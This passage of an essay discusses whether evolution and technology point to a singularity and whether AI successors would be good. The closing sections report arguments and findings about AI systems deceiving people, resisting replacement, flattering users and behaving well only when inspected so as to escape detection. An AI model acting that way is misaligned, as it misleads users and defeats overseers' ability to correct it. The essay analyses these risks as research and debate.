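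The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in human history but warned readers not to trust it. His paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* lists turning points, each about half as far from 2040 as the last, starting with the spread of modern humans some 40,000 years ago. He points out that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the end of the series. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that printing reached Europe around 1444, that Columbus crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and that the Reformation followed about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the series would end in 1540. Schmidhuber suspects that such patterns appear because people and history books give equal space to longer stretches of time the further back they go.

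The figures for population and output still show that growth sped up, and they don't depend on anyone's idea of what was important. But given these objections, milestone lists add little to those figures. Modis and Panov used different sources, which doesn't help much if both had the same habit, and both were writing around 2000.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that people will not forget the greatest milestones, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten. The lists probably include too many recent milestones rather than too few old ones. When a friend told Modis that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would know what it was in a thousand years.

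### Growth that levels off

Modis draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil, although Kurzweil used his data. He thinks that growth in nature follows an S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the date when growth is halfway there, and α the steepness. At first an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential curve. When the S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher. Modis argues that a technology cannot affect society seriously until it has reached about a tenth of its ceiling, so the trends that excite Kurzweil have at most 14 times as far to go.

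Modis is right that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, but the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to where the ceiling is. One of his S-curves for world population levels off at 1.75 trillion people. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. By 2024 Nvidia was making chips with about 104 billion transistors, more than thirty times as many as the Intel processor he took as his latest case.

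When Modis fitted an exponential curve to his milestones, it predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and then infinite change within about two years. The S-curve predicted the next milestone in 2033. About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential curve's milestones had not appeared, and he took this as confirmation that there would be no singularity.

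Modis then decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023. That was ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted and 14 years later than the exponential curve predicted, so it hardly favours either. He now expects the next milestone around 2050, with change slowing down. But someone who counts the mathematical proofs of 2026 as a separate milestone gets a gap of only three years after 2023. A test like this can't settle much as long as the forecasters also decide what counts as a milestone.

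### Would evolution produce technology again?

Even if evolution has sped up, it need not have been heading towards any particular outcome. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objects that Kurzweil treats the universe like an acorn growing into an oak. An acorn grows into an oak because it contains genes shaped by selection, and nobody has found anything similar for the universe. Kurzweil's six epochs also follow only the branch of life that led to people, and a history that followed the ancestors of beetles would lead to beetles just as smoothly.

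In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding life to the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. He thought that different species would survive by chance, and that probably nothing like human intelligence would appear. Simon Conway Morris, whose work on Cambrian fossils Gould had relied on, disagreed. He pointed to convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages independently evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, each evolved eyes with a lens.

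Kevin Kelly uses the same evidence in his book *What Technology Wants*. Wings evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and both bats and dolphins find prey by echo. He concludes that physics and chemistry allow only a limited number of good designs, so evolution keeps producing them. He thinks the details could have differed, so some animal was bound to fly, but it didn't have to have feathers.

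Biologists have run a small version of Gould's experiment. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. All twelve became better at growing in his flasks, which supports Kelly. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population taken at different times. Trillions of cells from the first 15,000 generations never produced the new ability, while later samples sometimes did. An earlier mutation, with no obvious connection to citrate, had apparently made it possible. Evolution can therefore be repeatable in some respects and depend on accidents in others.

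Technology looks more like a trait that evolves rarely, such as the ability to use citrate, than one that evolves repeatedly, such as wings. Crows and chimpanzees make simple tools, but only the human lineage has built up technology over many generations. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver treats isolated lands such as Australia, New Zealand and Madagascar as separate experiments. None of them produced a species like ours before people arrived, but they amount to only a handful of trials. Our own existence doesn't count as another trial, because people could ask the question only on a planet where such a species had evolved, however rare such planets are.

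The case for inevitability is much better once people exist. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable when its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know in advance what it will be. The blog (Roughly) Daily gives later examples, such as the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 cases, and noticed that the phenomenon itself had been discovered repeatedly since the early nineteenth century. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* adds the condition that enough researchers must be paying attention to the problem.

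Merton's condition largely explains how an invention can be nearly certain even when no single team is likely to succeed. If 100 teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of solving a problem in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 96 percent. This makes Edison replaceable, as Kelly says, since Joseph Swan had a light bulb too.

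However, such inventors usually read the same journals and bought the same parts, so their success shows little about what a separate civilisation would do. Farming and writing are better evidence, because people in the Americas and the Old World developed them without contact. The wheel, though, is evidence that separate civilisations don't always develop the same technology. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as anyone knows, never built carts, and they had no horses or oxen to pull them.

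### Does evolution push towards complexity?

A trend can also appear without anything pushing it. Suppose a thousand lineages start at the lowest level of complexity, and at every step each one moves up or down a level with equal probability, except that a lineage at the lowest level can only move up. After 100 steps the average is about 8 levels above the lowest, and after 400 steps it is about 16. The average rises because complexity has a lower limit but no upper limit. The biologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages are more likely to move up than down even when far from the lower limit. If 60 percent of moves are upward, the average rises by 20 levels in 100 steps, and simple lineages become rare.

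Gould thought that the growth of complexity was passive, and compared it to a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall and sooner or later falls into the gutter on the other side. The main evidence is that bacteria still thrive after more than three billion years. A more direct test is to compare ancestors with their descendants. McShea did this for the backbones of several groups of mammals and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. Backbones alone can't settle the question for all of life, but a general drive towards complexity should have shown up in them.

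If the trend is passive, complex organisms were still likely to appear eventually, since some lineages drift far above the minimum complexity needed for life. But they could have been complex in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with building machines.

Technology is closer to a driven trend because inventors try to improve things. But they aim for whatever people want, which is sometimes simplicity. A jet engine, for example, has far fewer moving parts than the piston engine it replaced. Kurzweil's last three epochs may therefore have a direction that his first three lacked, but if so, it comes from people's choices and can change with them.

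### Heirs, successors and overlords

Even if evolution has no destined outcome, machines could still replace people, and some researchers would be pleased. The roboticist Hans Moravec calls future robots our "evolutionary heirs". *The Six Epochs* quotes his prediction that they will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people already pass on far more through culture than through genes. On this view, a machine that learned from us would inherit the part of us we care about most. He expected these machines to support us at first and later go their own way, as grown children do, while humanity faded like an aged parent.

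Moravec's appealing comparison of machines to children depends on his forecast that they will "share our goals and values". If that forecast is wrong, his reason for welcoming them disappears. Parents can also outlive a disappointing child's mistakes, but a species that has handed over its world may not outlive the mistakes of its successors.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward, gave four reasons for expecting succession on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. He said that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He also argued that people should be glad, because people and other living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while AI's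 makers can understand and redesign it. Sutton sees the change as one of the great stages in the history of the universe and thinks people should be proud of starting it. He says it is up to us whether we regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

The last of Sutton's four reasons is the least secure. Modis observes that the most intelligent people are rarely the richest or most powerful. That is true among humans, but the gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees is larger, and people decide what happens to chimpanzees. Sutton's forecast could well be right, but pride in a great change does not show that the change is good for anyone, and today's developers understand rather poorly how their largest models work.

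Kurzweil doesn't expect machines to succeed people, because he thinks that people will merge with their machines and that the result will still be human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which criticizes him, reports his promises of a world without poverty or disease, where people are also funnier and better at music. But he also warns that the same powers will serve destructive impulses.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that if machines demanded their rights with "originality, humor, and wit", people would have to grant them. If such machines then made humans obsolete, he would "salute our new overlords". But he did not share Kurzweil's confidence that this would happen soon.

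| Writer | Forecast | Would it be good? |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, in 1863 | Machines will rule people | No, so people should destroy them |
| Moravec | Machines will succeed people | Yes, as heirs |
| Sutton | Machines will succeed people | Yes, on the whole |
| Kurzweil | People will merge with machines | Yes |
| *The Singularity Is Far* | Not soon | Yes, if the machines had minds worth admiring |

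Wit was a better test in 2008 than it is now, because chatbots can produce jokes on request. Nick Bostrom has described a future full of technical marvels in which nobody is conscious, and called it a "Disneyland without children". If our successors felt nothing, most of the reasons for welcoming them would fail, even if they wrote better symphonies than we do. No one currently has a reliable way to tell whether they would feel anything.

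### Does "more evolved" mean "better"?

Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics" that something isn't good just because evolution produced it. He accepted that the struggle for existence had produced people, including their moral feelings. But it had also produced their cruelty, and he said that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He also said that "fittest" does not mean "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

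Huxley compared society to a garden, which survives only as long as the gardener keeps out the plants that would otherwise take over. He said moral progress depends on combating the natural process instead of imitating it. He expected this effort to fail eventually, when the Earth could no longer support life, but he didn't think that was a reason to give it up. So even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, Huxley's reasoning could still justify resisting it.

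The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "more evolved" does not mean "better". He was criticizing Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" and often wrote as if more evolved conduct were better conduct. Moore replied that it always makes sense to ask whether something more evolved is also good. If the two terms meant the same thing, the question would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. He granted that Spencer might have had another argument, that more evolved conduct is better because it brings more pleasure. But then the pleasure makes it good, and Spencer would have to show that evolution increases pleasure.

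Philosophers still dispute Moore's larger claim that goodness cannot be a natural property. One objection is that people once wondered whether water was H₂O, even though it is. The argument against Spencer survives this objection, because someone who infers "good" from "evolved" still has to explain why one follows from the other. Likewise, people who want humans to stay in charge cannot show that our species ought to rule just by pointing out that evolution made us care about it.

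### Would selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that evolution gives people a reason to fear their successors. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, since there will be many different ones, developers will base new versions on old ones, and some versions will spread more than others. He expects competing companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions to whichever systems win, and he expects the winners to deceive people, gather power and resist replacement, because such behaviour helps them spread. He calls these traits selfish in the sense that biologists call genes selfish, which requires no malice.

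Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection can favour almost anything, depending on who selects. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia and let only the tamest reproduce. Within a few decades most of them were eager for human company. Boudry and Friederich think that customers will likewise choose obedient and harmless AI, even in a ruthless market.

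Events since then suggest that human selection is not so reassuring. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o far too flattering, partly because the company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. When it replaced the model that August, so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. The model's pleasing manner had helped keep it in use, without any planning by the model. OpenAI nevertheless retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

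In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained small language models to win over simulated customers and voters. In one case, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. In another, vote share rose by 4.9 percent and disinformation by 22.3 percent. Such behaviour appeared even when the models were told to be truthful. This supports Hendrycks's central point that competition can reward a trait nobody asked for, but it is not yet the process he describes, because the audiences were simulated and no model reproduced.

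Whether such a trait spreads depends on what it costs when people notice it. Suppose that a deceptive system wins 10 percent more customers than an honest one in each round of competition, and that inspectors catch and remove 15 percent of the deceptive systems per round. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then changes by a factor of

1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935

per round, and the deceptive ones die out. If the inspectors catch fewer than about 9 percent, the deceptive ones take over instead. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning in 2026 that tests may miss rare failures is therefore serious, because systems that behave well only during tests would lower the rate at which inspectors catch them. Huxley's gardener had an easier job, since weeds don't look like roses during an inspection.
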